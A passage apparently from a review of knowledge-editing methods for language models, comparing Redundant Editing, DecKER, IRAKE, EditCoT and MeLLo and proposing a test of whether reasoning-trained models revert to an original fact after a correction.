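Redundant Editing, from He and colleagues, is an option when a single fact must go into the weights quickly, but it is hard to recommend because it damages neighbouring facts.

In the second situation, DecKER is the simpler choice for questions with a predictable chain of facts, and it was faster than the other methods in its own test. IRAKE may be better when the stored edits are worded or divided in unexpected ways, because it fits its subquestions to the edits. Both worked with GPT-4o-mini, which developers can use only through its inputs and outputs. EditCoT is better suited to edits that are long passages or instructions instead of single facts, but someone has to train and run its editor.

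Reasoning-trained models need a separate test before anyone relies on these rankings, because nearly all the experiments used ordinary models. MeLLo compares a short tentative answer with the store, but a reasoning-trained model may first write several hundred words that MeLLo does not check. If that text reasons toward the original fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the correction to "London" will come after it, and the model may return to the earlier reasoning at the next step. A tester can measure this by keeping the full text of every model call, including any trace before a subquestion's answer, and counting how often the original fact returns after a correction.
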